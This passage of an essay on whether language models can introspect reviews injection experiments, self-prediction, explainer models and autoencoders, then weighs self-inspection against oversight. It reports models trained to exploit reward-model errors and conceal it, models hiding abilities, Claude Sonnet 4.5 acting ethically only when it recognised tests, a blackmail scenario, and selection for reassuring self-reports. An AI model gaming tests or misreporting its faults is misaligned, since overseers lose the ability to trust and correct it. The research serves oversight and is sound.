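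Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. When it names the right concept, it does so because the injection makes it more likely to mention that concept. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice something real about their thinking but make up the details.

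Experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. The researchers gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts, in an order that changed between trials, and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a number, the model couldn't succeed just by naming the concept. A perfect answer would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information, and the researchers recovered up to 1.66 bits from a late layer. The model almost always identified "programming" but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that these results show only that the injected pattern is still present, not that the model has recognised it as an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. They also found that identification was best under a prompt where detection was no better than chance, which again suggests that a model can identify an injected concept without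 detecting the injection.

### Is the model just more likely to answer "yes"?

An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or disturb it enough to weaken a confident "no". Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. But in a much smaller Llama model, with 8 billion weights, a general shift towards "yes" explains all the apparent detections.

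Easy factual questions are a weak control, because the model is much more certain of those answers than of its answer about injected thoughts. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, injections moved the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on easy questions, but by up to 25.8 points on questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injected thoughts. Disturbance from the injection therefore explains part of the effect, at least where the model is already unsure.

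Lederman and Mahowald used control questions that closely resembled the original one. At one layer and injection strength where the Qwen model detected injections well, it also reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of coherent replies and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself, so detection at those layers is weak evidence that it can report its own activations. But at the layers where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, none of the control questions produced as many affirmative answers as the question about itself.

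In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues tested the bias more directly in Gemma, a 27-billion-weight open model from Google. If detection depended only on how far an injection pushed the activations in a single "yes" direction, an injection and its exact opposite could not both trigger it, since one would push towards "yes" and the other away. The researchers injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then the reverse, B − A. Both injections triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs when the two concepts were easy to detect on their own, and for 3.2% of pairs when they were hard to detect.

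They also swapped parts of the vectors between easy and hard concepts. Swapping only the part along the direction separating the two groups cut detection of the easy concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping everything else cut it to 44.4%. Detection therefore depends substantially on both that direction and the rest of the vector.

*Introspection or entropy?* is more negative about open models in general. It also compares how injections affect answers to the introspection question and to unrelated factual questions, and concludes that current open models don't meet the conditions that would distinguish introspection from reports that merely correlate with internal states.

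### How detection works inside Gemma

Macar and colleagues traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features, which are patterns of activation that the network uses as units. The "gates" promote the answer "no" by default, and the "evidence carriers" respond to injected vectors and suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these all act on the same set of gates. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings, because a suppressed gate can indicate that something is unusual without indicating what it is.

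The ability to detect injected thoughts appears late in training. Before Gemma had learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injected thought in 42.3% of control trials and about as often in injection trials. To find out which stage produced the ability, the researchers examined OLMo, a 32-billion-weight model whose developers have published versions from each stage of training. OLMo first showed the ability after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. Earlier training to imitate good replies had not produced it. The topic of the pairs made little difference, and none of this training was meant to teach the model to detect injections.

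The same training may also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues edited Gemma's activations to remove the direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding one trained vector to the model raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, without increasing false alarms. Training can also produce the ability in small models, such as the 7-billion-weight model in *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), which at first detected only 1.2% of injections. But in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small model to detect every injection, and it improved little on related tasks, so a high score may reflect a narrow skill.

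### An altered activation or an odd prompt?

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection trials are the only unusual ones. A model that detects anything unusual would therefore score as well as one that detects changes to its activations. Singh and colleagues separated the two possibilities by adding a third kind of trial, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but the researchers injected nothing.

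Two open models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and Qwen3 with 32 billion, reproduced Lindsey's result, detecting some injections with very few false alarms. Both also labelled the obsession prompts as injected thoughts. Singh and colleagues then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and no interference. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that there had been no interference. Gemma also largely reproduced Lindsey's result but failed with three options.

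Even a good internal monitor might fail this test by confusing a prompt about an obsession with an injection, since the two may change the model's activations in much the same way. Singh and colleagues accept that a monitor could detect what a state contains without detecting its source, and that training could probably teach models to distinguish the sources. They conclude only that success in the original experiment is not enough to show introspection. Passing their own test wouldn't be enough either, because a simple rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large could detect many injections without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

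Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of evidence, a 2025 experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they caused in a model. After seeing some sentences with their group labels, the model could often label new ones correctly. This could suggest self-knowledge, since the labels come from the model's own activations, but Singh and colleagues found that the task can be done without access to them. A simple classifier did as well or better using only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them. When they broke the link between the labels and the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always chosen the more common label.

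### Which results survive the controls?

After a year of such studies, Shiller (*LLM Introspection*, December 2026) repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much each alternative explanation could account for. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors explain much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it. The most plausible candidates for introspection are closed models that outsiders can't test directly, so Shiller argues that researchers with special access now have to show that their models are different.

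In several large models, changing the activations can alter a model's report before anything in the output reveals the change. At some layers, the change affects the report more than it affects answers to closely matched control questions. There is much less evidence that the models can identify the content of the change, and in the open models that Singh and colleagues tested, the reports weren't specific to changes in activations.

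The prefilling experiment is harder to explain as a reaction to oddness, because there the injection made the model less likely to report that something was wrong. But it doesn't prove introspection, since the word may simply have been more predictable with bread already present in the model's earlier activations.

All these experiments add an artificial pattern, so they may reveal little about what a model can report in normal use. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a technique that identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at any point. The model can report these concepts, control them and use them flexibly in its reasoning, but a much larger amount of its processing is automatic. If this is right, a model might describe some of its reasoning accurately and still be unable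 to report most of what its network computes.

### How this compares with a quine

A quine contains an exact and complete description of its own text, but that description would fail one of Lindsey's conditions, because it stays the same when someone edits only the code it describes. A model that detects an injection does better on this condition, because a change in its state changes its report without anyone updating a stored description. The quine is more accurate, however, since an unedited quine always describes itself correctly and the model usually misses the change in its state.

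A program that can read only its own text has to simulate itself to determine what is in its memory. A transformer can use information from its actual earlier activations without simulating itself, because attention passes that information to later layers. But the information is a mixture that training has selected for predicting text, and no part of the standard design turns it into a readable list.

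Models can also lack simple, fixed facts about themselves. In *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), the latest Claude and OpenAI models without a system prompt (the instructions an operator places before a conversation) could identify their family but not their tier or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, a lower-tier model, gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. Web access and the ability to test themselves with code barely changed the models' views. The little change there was came mostly from working out when their training data ended and assuming they were released after that date. In ordinary chat products, the operator puts the model's name in the system prompt, much as a programmer puts the string in a quine. If the operator switches to a new model without updating the prompt, the new model may give the old one's name.

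## Can a model be trained to explain its own workings?

A language model can be trained to describe some of its own workings better than an unrelated model trained on the same examples can. But a closely related model often does just as well, and on one task an unrelated model did better. The training also changes the model, so a description that was correct when training began may be wrong by the end.

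### What is privileged access?

A model can describe itself correctly without using information from inside itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, give the example of a model that reports being bad at three-digit multiplication. If its training data included many corrections of its answers, another model could reach the same conclusion from that data. They therefore count a report as introspective only if a stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, fails to give the same report.

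This test looks for privileged access, an advantage a model has in describing itself over another model given the same data and resources. Belinda Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, counts the computation a model uses to answer among those resources, along with access to the described model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise a model could win by running itself on a few prompts and observing the results, which any other model with the same access could also do. (The essay's heading gives the date as February 2024, but its citation entry has February 2026, and it discusses Li's own research from November 2025.)

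### Models that predict their own replies

Binder and colleagues tested models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Llama model with 70 billion weights. For each pair of models, M1 and M2, they did the following:

1. They gave M1 prompts, such as the start of a sentence, and recorded a property of each reply, such as its second character.
2. They trained M1 to name this property when they asked what it would have replied. M1 had to answer at once, without writing out the reply or any reasoning.
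3. They trained M2 to answer the same questions about M1.
4. They tested both models on new kinds of prompt.

Asking for a property matters because a model could give the reply itself by ignoring the question and just responding to the prompt.

Llama predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted its own replies more accurately (49.4%) than Llama did (36.6%). More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

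The models also learned to predict how their answers would vary, although the training examples gave only the most likely answer to each question. Suppose a model asked for an animal replies "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When asked to predict the second character of its answer, it should say "a" 70% of the time. On questions about animals, training reduced Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. Training GPT-4o on Llama's behaviour brought the error down only to 21.3.

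Binder and colleagues suggest that the models do this by self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", a model might arrive at "Fuji" in its middle layers and use later layers to pick out its second letter, "u". They did not look inside the networks to check, but self-simulation would explain why the models could not predict the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. A network has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token, so it can't work through a whole story before it answers. The self-simulating programs in the second section had a similar limit.

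Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", a trait that matters more to users. After the researchers trained both models to predict Llama's behavior, Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

### Would a near twin do as well?

GPT-4o may have done badly at predicting Llama just because the two models differ so much in training data, design and size. A person can often guess how their identical twin will react by imagining their own reaction, without any access to the twin's mind. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included near twins in its comparison, namely versions of the same model trained from different random starting weights.

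They tested 21 open models with no training in self-description. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct preference comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences:

> direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

To measure the model's stated preference, the researchers asked it which of two sentences was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. For the choice between sentences, they averaged over both orders to offset any bias towards the first. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than those of a nearly identical model.

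The models' answers about which sentence was grammatical correlated no better with their own probabilities than with a near twin's. On 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough for a difference to show, the correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. After adjusting for how similar two models were, a model's answers matched its own probabilities slightly less well than expected. The models usually picked the grammatical sentence by either method, so they had understood the question.

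A second experiment, on which of two words better continued a text, gave the same result. The texts included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct continuation, so models couldn't agree on them merely because they all gave the correct answer.

The two sets of results are compatible. Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training, and needed 30,000 examples to improve. Ordinary training may leave a model without this ability even if special training can produce it. Song and colleagues accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. But their criticism of the comparison still holds, because none of Binder and colleagues' pairs were nearly identical models.

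Another of Binder and colleagues' experiments partly answers it. They took a GPT-4o model that had learned to predict itself and changed its behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from a Claude model, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about its earlier self should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

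### Training models to explain their computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what happens inside a network as well as what it outputs. They used existing analysis tools to produce correct answers, then trained an explainer model to give those answers directly. There were three tasks:

- **Features:** The explainer receives a pattern of activations in place of a word and describes the text that produces it. If the pattern is strong at "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names".
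- **Interventions:** The researchers run a model on "Paris is the capital of" but replace some activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the model's answer changes, and to what.
- **Inputs:** A multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B". The explainer predicts whether the model's answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table compares a Llama and a Qwen model, each with 8 billion weights. The feature scores measure how well another model can predict the real activations from the description, where 100 is perfect. The other scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

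| What the explainer describes | Explained by itself | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's features, of the kind used in training | 45.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama's whole activations on ordinary text | 49.7 | 21.1 |
| Interventions on Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Interventions on Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Effect of hints on Llama | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Effect of hints on Qwen | 62.7 | 14.6 |

In five of the six rows, the model explains itself better than the other model explains it. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the feature examples, Llama reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own, lower final score. This is useful because labelled features take a lot of resources to produce.

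The feature results don't meet Song and colleagues' standard, however. Llama 3, a slightly earlier model with the same design, explained the features of Llama 3.1 about as well as Llama 3.1 did, scoring 44.6 and 49.3 on the first two measures. A much larger Llama with 70 billion weights scored only 39.5 and 12.6. Its activations are lists of a different length, so it needed an extra component, which started with random weights, to convert the smaller model's activations. Training this component first to align the two models' activations raised the scores to 45.2 and 33.8. Much of a model's advantage on this task seems to come from already representing information in the same way as the model it explains, and a close relative represents it in nearly the same way.

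In the intervention task, the explainers may not have relied much on the activations they received. When the researchers trained Qwen without the inserted activation, it still got 59.9% of the answers about itself exactly right, which is better than Llama did with the activation. A model can probably predict how it would complete a sentence about a capital city without examining the intervention. Li's essay warns about such shortcuts, noting that "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the" in that sentence.

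The hint task is the clearest failure, since Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama explained itself. Li and colleagues note that each explainer still did better on itself than on the other model, and suggest that a large difference in ability can outweigh privileged access. This explanation is reasonable, but Llama had hardly learned the task. It scored 21.0% before training, mostly by repeating the hint, and lower afterwards. Qwen did need the training, since the untrained version predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions so that about half the answers would change.

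### Adapters that report learned behaviour

The third section described Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes an altered model name what it has learned. They built it in four steps:

1. They trained hundreds of variants of one Llama model, each with a known behaviour, such as playing a car mechanic who downplays safety problems.
2. They attached the same adapter to every variant and trained only the adapter, so that each variant would describe its behaviour when asked.
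3. They collected reports from variants they had held back, had another model score them, and trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones.
4. They attached the finished adapter to new variants and questioned them.

Every variant uses the same adapter, so the adapter can't just store one answer for all of them. Any difference between the variants' reports must come from their own weights.

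The adapter worked on some models that were very different from those in its training. Nine variants had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. When the researchers summarised each variant's reports as five guesses, the guesses included the correct behaviour in 57.8% of attempts. The reports described the missing refusals but never mentioned the code. Ten earlier methods had failed to reliably identify two models trained to hide some of their abilities. Hidden abilities were mentioned in 33.0% of the reports from these two models, but also in 15.8% of reports from similar models that weren't hiding any.

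A harder test used a model trained to exploit 52 supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model reported 16 of the 52 resulting behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the goal behind them, which was to get high scores. A list of habits is useful to an investigator but may not be enough to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

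Shenoy and colleagues argue that the adapter brings out knowledge the model already has. In a model with 14 billion weights, a minimal adapter on a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance, and an adapter that small could hardly contain much knowledge of its own. Larger models also benefited more: with adapters, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in the one with 14 billion, but it stayed below 10% at every size without them. Shenoy and colleagues leave open whether this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense. To find out, they would need to give a different model the same examples and see whether it could describe the variants just as well.

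### Feeding a model its own activations

*Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers pass a list of activations through a small adapter and insert the result into a prompt in place of a word. The model then describes what that "word" means. The researchers train the adapter on activations whose meaning is already known.

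An earlier method had no training and simply multiplied h by a number, α. This worked only within a narrow range of α, which differed from one list of activations to another, and the model sometimes produced sensible descriptions that were entirely made up. The trained adapter learns α and also adds a fixed list of numbers, b:

> f(h) = αh + b

For example, if h is (1, 0, 2), α is 3 and b is (0.5, −1, 0), the model receives (3.5, −1, 6). If each list has 4,096 activations, the adapter has 4,097 numbers to learn. An adapter that could transform every direction separately would have about 16.8 million.

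The small adapter usually works better on new data because it scales every direction equally and so can't memorise descriptions of particular activations. AE Studio reports that much of the improvement comes from the bias b. Since b is the same for every activation h, it carries no information about any particular one and can only help the model use information already in h. This method therefore gives stronger evidence than most that the description comes from the model and not from the training examples.

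### Natural language autoencoders

All these methods need examples with known answers, and nobody knows the full meaning of a typical activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by testing whether an explanation contains enough information to rebuild the activations. They start with three copies of one model:

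1. The target stays unchanged and supplies the activations, h, from one of its layers.
2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word and writes a few short passages of text.
3. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, receives the text and tries to produce h.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction, and adjusts the reconstructor to make fewer errors.

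A reconstruction scores 0 if it is no better than always giving the average activations, and 1 if it is perfect. The researchers' autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Text can score well without being true or even readable. In some early runs, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both halves on summaries written by another Claude model. They also checked whether the explanations contained a private code by paraphrasing them or translating them into French. The reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

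Editing an explanation can also change what the target does. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and asked it to complete the rhyme. Before the model had written anything, the explanation of its activations at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the explanation, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the model's activations, and applied that change. About half the time, the second line then ended with "mouse" or "house".

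The method helped trace a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language of the reply appeared in the explanations long before the model used it, as if the user were not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies.

### How reliable are the autoencoders?

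Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an AI auditor could find the motive behind a Claude model's odd habits. Like the model that Shenoy and colleagues examined, this one had been trained to exploit supposed errors in reward models and to hide that it did so. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The results also depended on the layer, as the output of an autoencoder for a later layer often mentioned particular habits but not the motive.

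It is also unclear where the information in the successful explanations came from. The target had learned about the errors from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target, so it had learned about the study too and might have mentioned it even if the activations did not contain it. The researchers acknowledge that a verbaliser can infer things that are not in the activations. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for the motive, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the target was computing at a particular moment.

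The autoencoders' explanations also sometimes mentioned testing when the model's own text did not. This happened in 16% of runs of a coding test for destructive actions and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Such explanations tended to become less common when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. In one test, where the model could blackmail an engineer, the explanations mentioned testing less often than the model's own text did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply, so they could easily have missed the relevant passage.

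The most serious known error is false details in the explanations. One explanation included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as a quotation from a prompt that did not contain it. Claims about the general topic are more reliable than specific ones, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

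The scoring method helps explain this. If a passage is about Korean royal records, naming a chronicle it never mentions still helps the reconstructor identify the general topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false but related claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, though less than deleting true ones. Readers can check claims about the prompt against its text, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

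The computing power required also limits the method. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each set of activations it explains, so explaining every token is impractical in texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The moving target

Li and colleagues and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a copy of the model, or another model, to describe an original that stayed fixed. After training, the explainer differs from the model it describes, which is fine for an outside audit. But Li's essay has a more ambitious aim, a model that people can use for ordinary work and then ask why it gave its answers. Training that model to describe itself may change its behaviour, making the descriptions it learned incorrect. Binder and colleagues encountered a mild form of this when self-prediction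 training slightly changed how Llama replied.

Suppose a model gives in to users who challenge it 60% of the time, and that training it to report a rate of x% changes its actual rate to 20 + x/2 per cent. If we train it to report 60%, it then gives in only 50% of the time. If we train it to report 50%, the actual rate falls to 45%, and training it to report 45% brings the rate to 42.5%. With further rounds, the rate approaches 40%. This is a fixed point, because a model trained to report 40% also gives in 40% of the time (20 + 40/2 = 40).

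Repeated training doesn't always reach a fixed point. Suppose training a model to report a rate of x% changed its actual rate to (100 − x)%. The fixed point would be 50%, but a model that started at 60% would alternate between 40% and 60%. Li lists three ways to deal with the changing labels: generate new ones continuously during training, update them from time to time, or keep the original ones and hope that the behaviour doesn't change much. None of these guarantees that training will settle on a correct description.

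### Why the recursion theorem doesn't help

The recursion theorem provides programs that work on their own text, which may seem to guarantee a self-explaining model. Let Q(x, y) be the task "if y asks about your behaviour, analyse program x and answer; otherwise, do ordinary work on y". By Kleene's form of the theorem, some program performs this task with its own text as x. If the analysis is correct and always finishes, the program describes itself correctly.

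But the quine construction can make a program as long as necessary. For a language model, it would add a separate routine for analysing the weights, and the network itself would be no better at explaining its workings. Training, however, has to fit both the ordinary work and the explanations into a fixed number of weights.

Rogers's form of the recursion theorem guarantees a fixed point for every rule that rewrites programs, but only because some programs never finish. If a rule turns any program into one that gives the opposite answer to a particular yes-or-no question, its fixed points are programs that never answer. Networks of a given design and size always answer if the software chooses the likelier of "yes" and "no". A rule that replaces every such network that answers "yes" with one that answers "no", and vice versa, therefore has no fixed point.

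Training is not designed to contradict a model in this way, so a fixed point may well exist, but it may be useless. A network that answers every question about its work with "I always reply OK", and replies "OK" to everything else, describes its work accurately. This matters because Li also proposes training in the opposite direction, changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations. That could make the model more predictable, but unless the training keeps rewarding good work, the model could become easy to explain by doing less.

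Self-simulation might reduce the moving-target problem. A stored description, like the string in a quine, becomes wrong when the thing it describes changes. But if a model predicts its reply using the same weights that produce the reply, changing those weights also changes the prediction. This may be why Binder and colleagues' altered GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour without any new labels. Even so, it was wrong about the new behaviour nearly two-thirds of the time, and the questions concerned only simple properties of short replies.

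## Does self-inspection help or weaken human oversight?

Self-inspection helps human oversight when people can check a system's reports against evidence the system can't alter. It can weaken oversight if developers reward reassuring reports, or if the system can act on its diagnosis before anyone reviews it. In experiments, models have correctly reported that training had made them more harmful, but some have rated themselves as nearly cured when they weren't.

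### Why ask the model?

Asking a model about itself takes a single prompt, whereas a behavioural test needs hundreds of prompts and someone to grade the replies. Developers also tend to test for the faults they expect. Suppose a company trains a model on quiz questions without noticing that many of the answers are wrong. The company might check whether the model has become worse at quizzes, but would have little reason to check whether it now insults people or recommends violence.

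Training a model on narrow material, such as wrong quiz answers or insecure code, can make it harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Asking the model a general question about how it would now behave might reveal the problem before anyone thought to test for it. Developers can ask such questions after every round of training, long before they release the model.

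A system that inspects itself may also find the cause of a fault, as Fan and colleagues' model did when it traced its low score to a failure to stop.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models can report this kind of damage. They trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to undo the damage by training the same models on correct answers or secure code.

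To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, collected 10 replies to each prompt, and kept only the worst one. Another model graded these replies, and they converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. For the self-ratings, they asked the models in four ways whether they were harmless or harmful. One way was to have the model answer an unrelated question in one of two languages, where one language stood for "harmless" and the other for "harmful". The models saw no examples of their own behaviour.

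The original models scored close to zero on both measures. The table gives the averages after each stage of further training.

| Further training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings rose and fell with the measured harm. Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. A developer who had asked these models about themselves would have had good reason to investigate.

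The second row is less encouraging. When the trivia models received correct answers, their self-ratings fell by more than three-quarters, but their measured harmfulness fell by only about two-fifths. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the self-ratings might have released these models too early.

The scoring may explain part of the gap. If a model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of 10 replies is harmful is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A self-rating of 0.14 could therefore fairly describe a model's typical replies even if the worst of 10 is often harmful. Overseers usually care about the worst replies, so they would need to ask about those specifically.

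It is also unclear why the ratings rose. A model that has learned to give wrong answers might call itself harmful just because "harmless" used to be the right answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because ratings also rose for the models trained on insecure code, which had no wrong trivia answers to imitate. Vaugrante and colleagues raise the similar possibility that training taught the models to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection.

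For oversight, where the ratings come from matters less than whether they would stay accurate if the model could gain from a good rating. Nothing in this training rewarded the models for hiding their faults. Vaugrante and colleagues therefore recommend self-reports as an addition to behavioural tests. They warn that self-reports are not sufficient for oversight, since a deceptive model could misreport even a fault it can detect.

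### The case against hyper-introspection

In the April 2025 essay *Therapist in the Weights*, David Manheim argued that developers should not build systems that are very good at inspecting themselves, an ability the essay calls hyper-introspection. Such a system could use tools to read its own weights and activations, trace a particular mistake to its cause, and propose or make a change to itself.

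Manheim illustrates the idea with a dislike of mushrooms. After at least a decade of being certain that they were disgusting, Manheim connected the dislike to a family story about eating one in the back yard at age three and needing a stomach pump. That connection led Manheim to try some mushrooms and start liking them. Manheim expects an AI system that can trace its tendencies to their origins to change them in the same way. The worry is that the system would use this self-knowledge partly to pursue its own goals, which might not be the ones its developers intended.

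People might be unable to tell when this was happening. Developers have only rough rules for when and why further training works, and Manheim doesn't expect their understanding to improve if they hand the analysis to the model. A system that understood itself better than its overseers did could propose a change they had no good way to assess.

In the essay, Manheim replies to four objections from an AI model that had read a draft. The first is that inspecting oneself and editing oneself are different abilities. Manheim agrees, but replies that the same companies are developing both to deploy them. This was speculative in 2025, as Manheim acknowledged. By November 2026, Fan and colleagues had built a small version of the loop, although an unedited copy of the model judged every change.

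Another objection was that networks are too complicated for a model to trace its behaviour through its own weights. Manheim accepts that this may be true and would welcome it. The evidence so far mostly supports the objection. Leading models have misread image classifiers thousands of times smaller than themselves, although they do better with tools. Manheim's argument is therefore mainly about future systems. He does not estimate how much more dangerous hyper-introspection would make them, and says only that it would bring a misaligned superintelligence closer.

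### Would opaque systems be safer?

The most important objection is that opaque systems are even harder for people to oversee. If a model gives no information about its workings, its overseers have to judge it by its behaviour, and it may behave well only when it detects a test.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in December 2025, reports that Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the activation pattern associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers who could read only the model's replies would have wrongly concluded that it was well aligned.

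Manheim says developers should not build systems smarter than humans. For present and near-future systems, Manheim recommends research on how people can oversee them in use, rather than on tools that also make the systems more capable. Manheim accepts that self-inspection could plausibly help people monitor systems of roughly human ability, but calls self-monitoring "a doomed approach" unless someone first solves alignment.

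That answer is about whether to build such systems, and it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether an existing model is safe to release. In the Sonnet case, people inspected the activations from outside the model, and the model didn't need access to their tools. Developers can therefore make a system more transparent to its overseers without making it more transparent to itself. This separation may not last, since a tool that helps researchers find a fault can also help an agent that gets hold of the tool.

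### Selecting for good reports

Manheim's other main argument is that if developers select models whose self-reports look good, they may end up with models that merely produce good-looking reports. Manheim compares this with OpenAI's warning about training a model on its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Penalising bad intentions in that text can teach a model to leave them out but still act on them.

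When a developer selects models by their self-reports, the reports stop distinguishing faulty models from sound ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 versions of a model have a serious fault. When asked, 80 of the faulty versions report the fault, and none of the sound versions do. If the developer discards those 80, 920 versions remain, of which 20 are faulty. The share of faulty versions has fallen from 10% to about 2%, but asking again will find none of the other 20, because every remaining version reports that it is sound.

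Training a model on its reports is riskier than using them once to discard versions. If a clean report is rewarded, the model is rewarded equally for losing the fault and for no longer reporting it. If the developer instead treats the report as a reason to investigate, repairs the fault and confirms the repair with other tests, the model isn't rewarded for changing what it reports.

Developers can also reward accurate reports instead of favourable ones. Shenoy and colleagues were able to do this with their introspection adapter because they knew which behaviour they had put into each model. This avoids Manheim's problem for the behaviours in the training set. It is harder to establish whether models would report faults that nobody planted as honestly, because there is no known answer to compare the report with.

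### A compiler that hides its own flaw

Programmers faced a similar problem long before language models existed. A compiler is a program that translates the source code people write into an executable the computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so they use the old version to compile the new one.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to exploit this in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He begins with a harmless example. Suppose a programmer wants a compiler to recognise the code `\v`, which stands for a character called the vertical tab. The programmer first writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new executable recognises `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number then appears nowhere in the source, but each new executable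 inherits it from the one that compiled it.

Thompson hid a flaw in the same way:

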